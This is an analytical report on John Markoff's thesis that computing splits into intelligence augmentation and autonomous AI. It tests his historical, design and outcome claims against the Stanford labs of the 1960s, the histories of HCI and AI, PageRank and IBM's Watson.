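# Intelligence augmentation versus autonomous AI: the thesis of John Markoff's Machines of Loving Grace and how it has fared

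## Markoff's book and the distinction it rests on

Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses computers, as in a spreadsheet, to extend what people can do while they still do or direct the work. Autonomous AI, such as a driverless car, carries out a task without a person directing each step. In *Machines of Loving Grace: The Quest for Common Ground Between Humans and Robots* (2015), the American journalist John Markoff argued that the history of computing divides along this line, between a tradition that extends people and one that replaces them. This thesis, the AI–IA split for short, concerns engineers' intentions as much as the machines they build.

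Markoff, who studied sociology in college, began writing about Silicon Valley in 1977 and joined the *New York Times* in 1988, where he stayed for 28 years. In 2013 he was on a *Times* team that won a Pulitzer Prize for ten articles on the business practices of technology companies. For much of his career he covered personal computing, the internet and computer security. In a Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), he said he had come to feel he was writing the same security story over and over, and that robotics and AI seemed to be moving faster. He got the idea for the book while researching an earlier one on the 1960s counterculture and the personal computer, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Man and Machine*. Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published it on August 25, 2015, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Harper's Magazine*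 printed a long excerpt the same month. Markoff wrote for general readers but also had a message for engineers. Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, where he was a visiting scholar in 2012–13, describes him in its notice of *Machines of Loving Grace* as urging developers to consider the consequences of their work.

The title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines people free of labor and back in nature under the care of benign computers. Markoff hears a note of irony in the poem. He said in Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots* that his editor picked the phrase over a more esoteric title Markoff had come up with.

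### The thesis and its paradox

Markoff's argument starts from two researchers who set up laboratories on opposite sides of Stanford University in the 1960s. John McCarthy, the mathematician who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to build a machine with the abilities of a person and thought it would take about ten years. Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer now remembered mostly for the computer mouse, wanted to give small groups of people tools to think and work better together. In *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*, Markoff writes that McCarthy wanted intelligent machines to replace people, while Engelbart wanted computers to add to what people could do.

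In Markoff's account, human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, inherited Engelbart's aims, and artificial intelligence inherited McCarthy's. In *The Transhuman Condition*, the *Harper's* excerpt, Markoff (2015) holds that the fields differ in ethics as well as technique. Researchers in human-computer interaction have mostly assumed that computers should assist people, while AI researchers have mostly not been concerned with keeping a role for the individual human in what they build.

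Markoff sympathizes with Engelbart, but he does not ask anyone to give up AI. In a 2015 interview with Todd Bishop of the technology news site GeekWire, he said the answer lay somewhere in "using AI technology for humans rather than to replace humans". But he also told PBS News Hour that he might have put a question mark after the title, because people could go down both paths and probably would.

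In *Pacific Standard*, Markoff describes intelligence augmentation and autonomous AI as "both a dichotomy and a paradox". The paradox is that technology that extends people's intellectual power can also displace them. He told Robohub that he wanted to solve this puzzle in the book.

The same software can replace some workers and augment others. One example is e-discovery software, which reads through the documents in a lawsuit and which Markoff began writing about around 2010. He told Bishop that it was displacing paralegals at $35 an hour and attorneys at $400 an hour because it could demonstrably read documents better than they could. But it augments the lawyer who keeps the case and runs the program, who can now search alone a collection that used to require a roomful of junior staff.

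Nine years after the book, Markoff (2024) stated the paradox more bluntly in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, writing that augmentation also "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary". He now suspected that the newest systems were "some strange amalgam of the two", with AI and IA merging as computers learned to use ordinary language.

### Three claims inside the thesis

Markoff presents the thesis as a single argument, but it contains three claims, about history, design and outcomes. This report separates and labels them because any one could be true while the others are false, and because different evidence bears on each.

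Markoff's historical claim is that two separate research communities grew from the two 1960s laboratories. In the 2015 NPR interview *How Close Are We Really to a Robot-Run Society?*, he said that they had progressed for 40 or 50 years largely without speaking to each other. Links between them would count against this claim, such as researchers who moved back and forth, methods that one side took from the other, common sources of money, or AI researchers who had always thought of themselves as augmenting people. Markoff mentions some of these links himself. He told Robohub that perhaps half of the AI field feels strongly about keeping humans in the loop, and that several well-known AI researchers, including two designers of Apple's voice assistant Siri, regard Engelbart as their hero. The two communities could still differ in philosophy, but these facts are harder to reconcile with the claim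 that they rarely talked to each other.

Markoff's design claim is that designers choose whether a system includes people or leaves them out. "Nothing is inevitable," he writes, rejecting a belief he often met in Silicon Valley, that technology evolves by itself and engineers merely carry out the work. He credits the computer scientist Alan Kay with the idea that whether machines become our slaves, masters or partners depends on how we design them. In an interview with Robohub, Markoff gave the example of Toyota, which had pushed toward fully automated assembly lines and then began putting workers back. An automated line may be very reliable, but it does not improve, whereas skilled workers notice ways to do the job better.

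Evidence that cost and competition push every company the same way would count against the design claim, because designers would then have no real choice. Markoff comes close to conceding this in *Harper's*, where he writes that it is becoming "rational" to design humans out for reasons of performance and cost, and that it would be "truly remarkable" if a Silicon Valley company rejected a profitable technology on ethical grounds. Evidence that buyers override designers' choices would also count against it. An employer can buy a tool designed to help workers and use it to cut staff instead. Markoff told NPR that designers make the choice "sometimes knowingly and sometimes unknowingly", which is a much weaker claim than that they control it deliberately.

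The outcome claim is that choosing augmentation keeps people employed and in control. Markoff mostly leaves this implicit. The Computer History Museum carries a more direct description of the book, in which designers have "a stark choice" between systems that improve human work and life and systems that replace humans entirely. When NPR host Terry Gross asked whether the distinction was partly about machines helping people work or leaving them unemployed, Markoff agreed.

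On employment, the claim would fail if companies gave workers better tools and then needed fewer workers. It would lose much of its point if companies automated whole tasks and employment held up anyway. The paradox already allows for the first possibility, so the outcome claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the thesis. Markoff had no settled view of the job numbers. He told Bishop that he had started out alarmed, but that a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had shaken him. Kahneman pointed out that China's workforce was about to shrink, and that the robots might arrive just in time. After reading widely in economics, Markoff concluded that "nobody has a clue".

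People can remain part of a system while controlling very little of it. Markoff saw something like this in a warehouse in upstate New York, which he described to NPR. In one half, small automated carts fetched the goods, and machines stacked and wrapped them, with no people involved. In the other half, workers with forklifts and pallet jacks raced around the floor, following a central computer's instructions through headphones. The designers had kept humans in that half, but it is difficult to say the arrangement extended anyone's abilities.

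A milder version appears in Markoff's (2015) essay for the website Edge, *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, which warns of "ceding individual control over everyday decisions" to algorithms and cites growing evidence that relying on GPS navigation weakens people's ability to remember and reason about space. A driver who follows a GPS is still driving, and so counts as augmented on almost any definition, but the worry is that the driver becomes less capable without the device.

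### Google's search engine and Google's car

In the *Harper's* excerpt, Markoff applies the distinction to two examples from Google, which he says has "yo-yoed between IA and AI applications and services".

Google originally ordered its search results with PageRank, an algorithm that its cofounder Larry Page developed as a graduate student. PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a recommendation. It divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page that many others recommend counts for more than a link from an obscure one. It repeats the calculation until the scores settle. People chose most of those links, so the ranking is roughly a weighted tally of human opinion about what is worth reading. Markoff classes PageRank as augmentation because it collected and pooled human decisions about the value of information. He writes that it can "perhaps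 be seen as the most powerful example of human augmentation in history". By contrast, he calls Google's driverless-car project "a pure AI", which replaces human agency and intelligence with a machine.

Two different tests could produce this result, and Markoff does not say which he is applying. The first is who does the work once the system is running. A person searching the web still frames the question, reads the results and decides what to believe, while a passenger in a driverless car does none of the driving. This matches how he put the distinction to Bishop, with AI as "taking the human out of the loop" and IA as "augmenting the human". The second test is where the intelligence comes from. PageRank relies on people's judgment, while the car uses its own. Markoff's remark about pooled decisions suggests this second test.

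His other examples do not fit it, however. In the same excerpt, Markoff describes a 2012 Google vision system that learned to recognize cats, among many other things, from ten million images taken from videos people had filmed and uploaded to YouTube. He treats that system as part of a new wave of AI. He also told Bishop about Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China, for which the company had combed the Chinese social web for questions and people's answers. All of these systems used human contributions, so using them cannot be what makes PageRank an augmentation. The distinction has to rest on whether a person still does or directs the task.

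Whether a system counts as augmentation or autonomous AI depends on which task is considered. If the task is ordering web pages, PageRank does it with no person directing the steps, and it took over work that the human editors of early web directories used to do. If the task is finding something out, the searcher still does it, with better equipment. A self-driving car can also be read both ways. It replaces the driver, but it lets someone who cannot drive cross town. Markoff defines the task broadly for search and narrowly for driving. Both choices are reasonable, but the opposite choices would reverse his labels.

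The result also depends on which people one counts. Markoff notes that critics accused Google of "siphoning intellectual labor" from vast numbers of people who did not know they were supplying it. He answers that the algorithm established an "unstated social contract", under which Google mined human knowledge, gave it back to society in searchable form and kept the right to make money from the results. But the people who created the web's links never agreed to that contract and were not paid for their part in the ranking. They benefited from searching like everyone else, but had no say over what the system did with their choices. PageRank augments its users, but calling it augmentation leaves open whether it does anything for the people whose judgments it pools.

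### Agents, delegation and the singularity

Some disputes about the thesis concern systems that were rare or hypothetical in 2015, such as agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal and take a series of actions, often with software tools, to reach it. Delegation means handing a whole task to a system and judging the result, instead of working through it together. Markoff told Bishop that as people delegate decision-making authority to software, there will be consequences that hardly anyone is thinking about, and CASBS treats the question of who will be responsible for them as central to the book. Delegation also makes it harder to distinguish IA from autonomous AI, because a person who delegates gives a form of direction by picking the goal and being able to reject the result, but does none of the steps in between.

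A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines that improve themselves take control of progress away from people. The writer Vernor Vinge, who quotes Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, found the word in an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

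Good's argument bears on the design claim because people can choose to keep humans in a system only while people are designing it. Markoff told Bishop in 2015 that machines were not designing themselves and would not do so "in our lifetime".

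## The two laboratories near Stanford in the 1960s

Markoff traces the AI and IA research communities to two laboratories on opposite sides of Stanford. John McCarthy founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) in the early 1960s (Markoff gives 1962 in *Harper's* and 1963 elsewhere). Douglas Engelbart set up the Augmentation Research Center at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a military-oriented think tank a few miles from the campus. But SRI also employed its own AI researchers, who were building a robot down the hall from Engelbart, so the AI–IA split did not fall neatly between the two laboratories. Some of Markoff's best evidence for the split comes from within SRI.

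### Engelbart's framework

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart (1962) set out a program to help people such as diplomats, executives, scientists and attorneys understand complicated situations and solve problems in them. He started from the observation that nobody does this with the brain alone. An educated adult already depends on what he called augmentation means, which he sorted into four classes. Artifacts are physical objects for handling things or symbols, from pencils to computers. Language covers the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology covers the procedures and strategies a person uses to reach a goal, and training gives a person the skill to use the other three.

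Engelbart called the whole arrangement the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. The computer is only one part of it, and a better computer might be of little use to someone with the wrong methods or no training. He therefore wanted researchers to redesign all the parts together and test the results by experiment.

Engelbart analyzed intellectual work as a hierarchy of smaller processes. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. Some processes happen entirely inside a person. Artifacts carry out others "without human intervention", as when a typewriter prints a letter after someone presses a key. Most useful work combines the two. Engelbart called the ability to pick the right processes and run them in the right order executive capability,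 and he attributed it to habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition.

Engelbart's idea of augmentation therefore included automation from the start. Machines could do steps by themselves, and his system still counts as augmentation because a person organizes the steps and makes the key decision at the end.

One of Engelbart's examples is an imaginary writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that prints an invisible code in the ink along with each letter. When the writer runs a stylus over a printed line, the machine types that line again. A person could then write down thoughts in any order and build a new draft from pieces of the old one. Engelbart argued that the effects of such a small change would spread through the whole hierarchy. Once revision is easier, a writer can handle a more complex argument and keep working files that used to be too much trouble, and these new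 habits create uses for further tools.

Engelbart suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their thinking. Making those tools worse was easier than making them better, so he also ran an experiment in which he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. He reasoned that a civilization with no better pencil would have kept different records and organized its commerce and government differently. The experiment showed that a bad tool hampers writing, but his broader ideas about language, thought and society remained conjecture.

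### NLS

Engelbart's group built these ideas into a program called NLS (oN-Line System), with funding from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). *A Moving Target*, a history of human-computer interaction (Grudin, 2012), credits Engelbart with laying the foundations of word processing and with inventing or refining several input devices, including the mouse. NLS could show text, graphics and video together in windows. Engelbart demonstrated it live for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco in 1968.

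Markoff writes that Engelbart wanted small groups of scientists, engineers and educators to "bootstrap" their projects with ever more powerful software, and so reach a "collective I.Q." higher than any member's. The mouse was a minor part of this plan. An article by the engineer Vannevar Bush, which Engelbart had come across during the Second World War, inspired him. Bush had proposed the Memex, a microfilm machine for storing and retrieving the world's knowledge, and Engelbart realized that computers could do this.

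NLS was hard to learn. Engelbart thought people should accept a difficult interface if mastering it gave them great power, which fits his framework, where training is one of the four means of augmentation. Grudin, citing the historian Thierry Bardini's 2000 book on Engelbart, reports that ARPA was impressed enough by the 1968 demonstration to install NLS, but then found it too difficult. This was one reason Engelbart lost his funding.

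### McCarthy's laboratory and Shakey

In Markoff's telling, SAIL was supposed to replicate all of a person's abilities in a machine. McCarthy's own account of AI's beginnings is more modest. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) quotes him on the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for which he had introduced the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wrote that the participants, apart from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, studied human behavior only for clues to effective methods and wanted to treat the computer as "a tool for solving certain classes of problems".

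Engelbart, unlike McCarthy, needed a theory of the person using a problem-solving tool. Many early AI researchers were mathematicians, and they favored tasks such as proving theorems and playing board games, where fixed rules apply to a small set of well-defined objects and researchers can judge a program without a user. This is good non-anecdotal evidence for Markoff's view that the two projects began with different attitudes to people.

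Shakey, the robot at SRI, belonged to McCarthy's side of the divide even though it was on the same corridor as Engelbart. It was a six-foot stack of sensors and electronics on motorized wheels, and a nearby mainframe did its computing. Markoff calls it the first mobile robot intended to be truly autonomous. Its sensors scanned the room, its software planned a series of actions, and the robot crossed the room or pushed one of the boxlike objects the researchers had scattered there. It often stood still for minutes before moving, and even in this simplified setting it frequently broke down or drained its batteries within minutes.

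Shakey's software outlasted the robot. Its designers developed A*, a method for finding the shortest path between two points. A* repeatedly extends the route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance to go, so it spends little effort on routes that lead the wrong way. Markoff writes that the mapping software in cars and phones uses techniques the team first developed, and he calls Siri a distant descendant of the project. If drivers who follow a phone's directions count as augmented, research on an autonomous robot has augmented an enormous number of people. This shows how easily methods crossed from one tradition to the other, though it doesn't prove that the researchers had augmentation in mind.

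### Markoff's evidence for a gulf

Markoff opens the *Harper's* excerpt with Bill Duvall, the son of a physicist at SRI. Duvall took all of Berkeley's programming courses in the mid-1960s, dropped out after two years and joined SRI, which assigned him to the Shakey team. He was disappointed by the robot and soon moved down the hall to Engelbart's project, which had captivated him. On October 29, 1969, he connected NLS to a computer in Los Angeles over a leased telephone line, the first connection on the network that would become the internet.

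Markoff presents Duvall as one of the first people to belong to both of "two rival engineering communities". The story is good evidence that SRI had two projects that appealed to people for different reasons, but weaker evidence for two communities, because Duvall could move between them without changing employers. In Markoff's telling, Duvall was also disappointed with Shakey more because it worked badly than because of any principle about keeping people involved.

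Markoff illustrates the hostility between the two sides with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a prominent AI researcher at MIT. He writes that when Engelbart went to MIT to demonstrate his project, Minsky complained that Engelbart was wasting research dollars on a glorified word processor. Markoff gives no date or source for the remark in the excerpt.

A better-known exchange between the two men is hearsay. Minsky supposedly declared that his field would make machines intelligent and even conscious, and Engelbart asked what Minsky was going to do for the people. Markoff quotes the story from Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), which says only that the two "are reputed to have had" the conversation at MIT in the 1950s. Kelly adds that the people who usually tell it are engineers trying to make computers more friendly and humane. The 1950s is also rather early for a meeting of "two gurus", since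 Engelbart did not publish his framework until 1962. The anecdote is better evidence of how Engelbart's admirers later saw the divide than of what the two men said.

*Life* magazine's 1970 article on Shakey is better evidence because it appeared at the time. In a passage Grudin quotes, Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. In another, Ross Quillian, also an AI researcher, hoped that people and such machines could work together, but said that if he had to choose sides, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Grudin argues that researchers who shared this vision saw little value in work on screen layouts, command names and text editors, since intelligent machines would soon solve any remaining design problems.

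Terry Winograd's career fits Markoff's account better than Duvall's does. As a graduate student at MIT in the 1960s, Winograd wrote a program that could converse with people. He later moved to Stanford's AI laboratory, as he describes in *An Interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (Norberg, 1991). During the 1980s he took part in seminars at Berkeley with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who persuaded him that intelligent machines had real limits. Markoff gives this as part of the reason Winograd left AI. Winograd then worked in human-computer interaction and, as Larry Page's adviser at Stanford, steered Page toward web search, which Markoff counts as augmentation.

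Winograd's departure shows that by the 1980s there were two fields, and that a person could leave one for the other on philosophical grounds. It is much weaker evidence about the 1960s. The boundary was also open before he left. In 1977 Winograd published a study of language understanding with the psychologist Donald Norman and others. According to Grudin, the study brought together AI researchers and people who would soon be prominent in human-computer interaction.

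Winograd also came to think that the most important division was between a "rationalistic" orientation and one centered on design. People often describe the two communities as having opposing views of how humans and computers should interact, but Winograd (2006), in *Shifting viewpoints*, saw "a deeper contrast that cuts across these communities" and found both orientations in each field. He still wants AI to augment human capabilities and has nothing against powerful algorithms, according to strategy+business' *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*.

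### Where the two names came from

Markoff also sees a sign of the split in the name "artificial intelligence". His slide presentation *Second Thoughts on Autonomy* quotes McCarthy as saying that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy thought the field's focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having "either to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru" or to argue with him.

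Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics* (1948), was also an early critic of automation. Two years later he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, about the choices people have in how they use technology, and he warned labor leaders in letters that software-controlled machines could destroy many of their members' jobs. Markoff told Robohub that McCarthy's break with Wiener put a tension "right at the root of artificial intelligence". McCarthy's stated reasons for the break were one technical and one personal; Markoff says he found Wiener bombastic and a bore. Neither reason concerned jobs or keeping people in charge, so the break does not show that McCarthy rejected Wiener's concern for workers.

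Markoff credits Engelbart with coining "intelligence augmentation", but the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby was already writing about amplifying intelligence in 1956. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argued that solving a problem largely means selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that many intelligence tests measure this power of selection. He thought machines could amplify it, just as they amplify physical power. The same year he published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in the collection *Automata Studies*. Its editors, according to the reading list *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), were Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. McCarthy thus helped publish an early proposal for amplifying intelligence, even though he was trying to get away from cybernetics.

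Ashby's idea did not require a human operator. In one of his examples, genes form a brain that develops into something better than the genes could have specified in detail. This example fits a machine that surpasses its designer at least as well as it fits a tool that a person uses.

Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier". During Engelbart's study, people had jokingly suggested that this was what he was after. He rejected the term at first because he hoped to match existing human intelligence to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system of a person and their tools. In that sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries. The idea of amplification predated Engelbart's laboratory, and his contribution was to build a research program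 around the person who would use it.

### Licklider and the shared infrastructure

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider is hard to place on either side. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) compared the partnership between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. He wanted people to set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions.

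Licklider based his argument for it partly on a study of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he had finished them, and hours more converting other people's measurements into a form he could compare. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but argued that computers could do these kinds of work better.

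He also distinguished symbiosis from systems in which people do only what engineers could not automate. People in such systems, he wrote, are there "more to help than to be helped". The description fits the warehouse workers with headphones whom Markoff discussed on NPR 55 years later.

Markoff uses the phrase "man-machine symbiosis" to describe the augmentation side, but Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and thought there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking until 1980. On that schedule, Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

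How much of this Licklider believed is disputed. He presented the concession as a way to avoid a dispute with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", so it was partly tactical, but by writing "other" he counted himself among them. Grudin considers him unconvinced by AI's grand vision, but Bardini thinks he foresaw machine thought that would surpass people and become independent of their direction. On either reading, Licklider worked for augmentation in 1960 without opposing AI. He treated the two as successive stages rather than as the rival philosophies Markoff describes.

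In 1962 Licklider became director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which gave him money to spend on both. The office then supported AI on a scale Grudin calls extraordinary. MIT's Project MAC, where Minsky worked, received, in 2009 dollars, $14 million for 1963 and more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s. Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, funded Engelbart from the same office. Markoff acknowledges that the Pentagon paid for both laboratories near Stanford, though this does not prove that they had the same aims. If Minsky did complain about wasted research dollars, he may have seen Engelbart as a competitor for the same budget.

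McCarthy's work on time-sharing is a more direct link, because it helped make computers interactive, which augmentation required. Most computers of the 1950s processed jobs in batches. An operator loaded the cards or tape, the program ran without interruption, and its author picked up a printout afterward, so nobody could work through a problem with the machine as it ran. Licklider pointed out that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person at a time, and he listed time-sharing, which divides a computer's attention among many users, as a prerequisite for symbiosis. McCarthy and the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey worked out the details. Grudin credits time-sharing with making interactive computing possible. He also notes that McCarthy, Minsky and Licklider all worked for the same research company, Bolt Beranek and Newman.

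### When two communities formed

Jonathan Grudin, a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), agrees with Markoff that HCI and AI stayed apart. He spent years working in or alongside AI groups, including ones at MIT and Microsoft, so he is well placed to judge this, though he is not a neutral observer. He found the separation puzzling because both fields study computing and intelligent behavior, and both claim Newell and Simon as founding figures.

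Grudin's chronology differs from Markoff's, however. HCI was hardly a field in the 1960s. Grudin writes that its influential laboratories formed during an AI downturn that began in the mid-1970s, at places such as Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and the University of California, San Diego. SIGCHI, the professional group at the center of his history, formed in 1982 and held its first conference the next year. Most attendees were cognitive psychologists and human factors engineers, who study how to fit equipment to its users. Computer scientists came in large numbers only after Apple's Macintosh succeeded in 1985.

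The line from Engelbart's laboratory to HCI is less direct than Markoff suggests. Engelbart was an engineer who wanted trained users, even if they had to work for their skills. SIGCHI researchers mostly studied people who could choose whether to use a computer, and they tested designs on first-time users. HCI also descends from Sketchpad, an interactive drawing program that Ivan Sutherland wrote as a graduate student on a computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Grudin thinks that Sutherland's 1963 thesis on it may be the most influential document in the history of HCI. AI already had a name and a group of researchers several years before McCarthy opened a laboratory at Stanford.

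Grudin's explanation for the separation is also more mundane than Markoff's. AI researchers pursued distant goals on expensive machines, and governments were willing to wait for results. HCI researchers wanted to improve products that large numbers of people were about to use. The fields competed for money and students, so HCI did well when AI was out of favor and struggled when AI recovered. During the AI boom of the 1980s, researchers and the press regularly announced that people would soon control computers mainly by talking to them. Grudin says this did not help relations between the fields, since it implied that work on other kinds of interface was pointless.

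None of these pressures depends on a disagreement about whether machines should replace people. But Grudin also describes a difference in aims that resembles Markoff's. He writes that AI "set out to devise an artificial rival to human intelligence", while HCI tried to improve applications as they came into widespread use. So the ethical difference Markoff describes may have been real but not the main reason the fields grew apart.

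AI and HCI always had some contact, though Grudin calls it sporadic. He names researchers who moved from AI into HCI or published in both, such as Jim Hollan, Gerhard Fischer and Eric Horvitz. In an opinion piece in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Lieberman (2009) describes the disagreement as one about methods, which is much narrower than a disagreement about whether to keep humans in the system at all. He argues that both fields want to make computers easier to use but have differed over whether to do it with "intelligence" or with "direct manipulation", in which people act on the objects on a screen themselves.

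The historical claim is therefore partly right. Two distinct projects existed near Stanford in the 1960s, and by the 1980s there were two fields with separate conferences and methods. But the projects shared sponsors, ideas and at least one programmer, and the fields also had other origins and separated for other reasons too. The claim that the fields progressed for 40 or 50 years with little communication between them is too strong, especially for the first 15 years or so, when one of them had barely formed.

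The separation was also easing before Markoff's book appeared. In 2009 Grudin wrote that AI and HCI were converging. Computing had become cheap enough to run machine learning on ordinary PCs, HCI researchers were adopting AI techniques, and AI researchers were learning to design for users.

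## Watson's Jeopardy! win and the spread of the thesis in journalism

In February 2011, four years before his book appeared, Markoff explained the AI–IA split to newspaper readers in *A Fight to Win the Future* (2011), part of The New York Times series "Smarter Than You Think". The article ran during the *Jeopardy!* match between IBM's computer Watson and two of the quiz show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, which was televised over three successive evenings. Other writers used the same contrast over the next few years, often citing a chess tournament as proof that people and computers work best together.

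### How Watson played

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer and phrase their response as a question. The clues are full of puns and allusions, and a wrong response costs money. IBM chose the game partly for business reasons. Thompson (2010) reported in *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?* that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had brought enormous publicity but little profit. A machine that answered questions in ordinary language might appeal to law firms searching for precedents or help desks that lose money on long calls.

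Earlier question-answering programs often relied on databases compiled by hand and could not answer questions outside them. In 2006 David Ferrucci, who later led the Watson project, tested IBM's most advanced program on 500 clues from past Jeopardy! episodes. Its confidence was rarely high enough for it to answer, and 15 percent of the answers it gave were right. Human champions are right 85 to 95 percent of the time when they buzz in first.

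Watson had no internet connection and drew on tens of millions of stored documents. More than a hundred algorithms analyzed each clue and generated hundreds of possible responses, which other algorithms ranked by plausibility. One check put a candidate back into the clue and searched again. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, Watson inserted "Nixon" and found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Another check compared dates. For a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes as the best candidate. Watson generally pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the top candidate was high.

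In practice games Thompson watched, Watson once lost four out of seven in a day. It was much better by the televised match, which it won with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reported that IBM's researchers acknowledged that the buzzer gave Watson some advantage. When Watson's confidence in an answer was high, it could buzz in as little as 10 milliseconds, and in the second round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. It answered "Toronto" in a category called U.S. Cities. Ferrucci explained that the responses in such categories often don't match the title, so Watson had given the title little weight.

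### What Markoff made of it

Markoff saw language as the turning point in automation's effect on jobs. He thought systems like Watson could replace human experts and hundreds of thousands of well-paid workers, and that virtually any job answering questions or handling transactions by telephone would soon be at risk. Economists had long argued that automation destroys some jobs but growth creates more. Their favorite example was farming, which once dominated the American economy and now employs less than 1 percent of the workforce. Markoff objected that all this had happened before machines began to "understand" human language.

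He compared these workers to bank tellers, whom he believed cash machines had quickly displaced. But the economist James Bessen has shown that the number of tellers in the United States rose while the machines spread. Although each branch needed fewer tellers, banks opened more branches. Automating a task can therefore increase the number of people employed in an occupation.

The essay also quotes an early form of the design claim from Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, who told Markoff that people who design tools and products should think more about these issues. Markoff was less sure that designers had a choice. He wrote in his report on the end of the match that intelligent machines would "perhaps inevitably" replace some people, though by 2015 he insisted that nothing is inevitable.

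Markoff wrote that the tension between AI and IA had been "at the heart of the progress in computing science". *Jobs* (Vocke, 2011), a commentary for the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, repeats his example of two news services. Yahoo's used a human editor with sophisticated computer tools to select stories, while Google's used an algorithm, which Markoff in 2011 treated as an example of AI. Four years later he counted PageRank, another Google algorithm that ordered what people read, as augmentation, apparently because he was now thinking of the reader instead of the editor.

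Watson is also hard to classify, because the same program would be autonomous AI in a quiz and augmentation in a clinic. On television it worked alone to beat human players, but IBM planned to sell it as a helper. The first product was to be a physician's assistant that doctors could question, which IBM was developing with Columbia University and the University of Maryland and hoped to offer in as little as 18 months. Ferrucci told Markoff that his model was the computer on *Star Trek*, which holds a dialogue with the person looking for information.

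Medicine turned out to be much harder for Watson than trivia. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on IBM's best-known hospital project, an adviser on cancer treatment, but the project stalled before doctors used it in regular care. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Watson neither replaced doctors nor augmented them very much. Both the fear in Markoff's essay and the hope in IBM's sales plan had depended on the technology working outside the studio.

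### Other writers and the same contrast

The history that Markoff drew on was already familiar from Howard Rheingold's *Tools for Thought*, first published in 1985. It tells the story of a few dissenters, Licklider and Engelbart among them, who wanted computers to amplify human thinking. Their opponents in his account are the people who ran the computer industry of the 1950s, rather than AI researchers. These people thought of computers as fragile, expensive devices for mathematical calculation. Rheingold includes Alan Turing, whom he credits with creating the field of artificial intelligence, among the "patriarchs" of the new tools, and gives a later chapter to "knowledge engineers", who built AI programs out of experts' rules.

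Rheingold could put AI on the same side as augmentation because he did not expect machines to replace the human mind in the foreseeable future. The conflict that interested him was between interactive computers and calculating machines. Markoff kept several of Rheingold's heroes but set augmentation against AI. His version made more sense in 2011, when interactive computers had completely won out and Watson was beating people at Jeopardy!, a game of language.

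Clive Thompson, who had reported on Watson for the *Times*, gave his 2013 book the same title as the newspaper's series, *Smarter Than You Think*, but applied the phrase to people instead of machines. Isaacson, in his *Book Review* piece on it, describes how Thompson opens with Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue and then turns to Kasparov's next experiment, which paired people with chess computers. Thompson was much more optimistic than Markoff. He used the contrast between augmentation and autonomous AI to argue that people who work with computers think better, whereas Markoff used it to warn engineers that they might leave people out.

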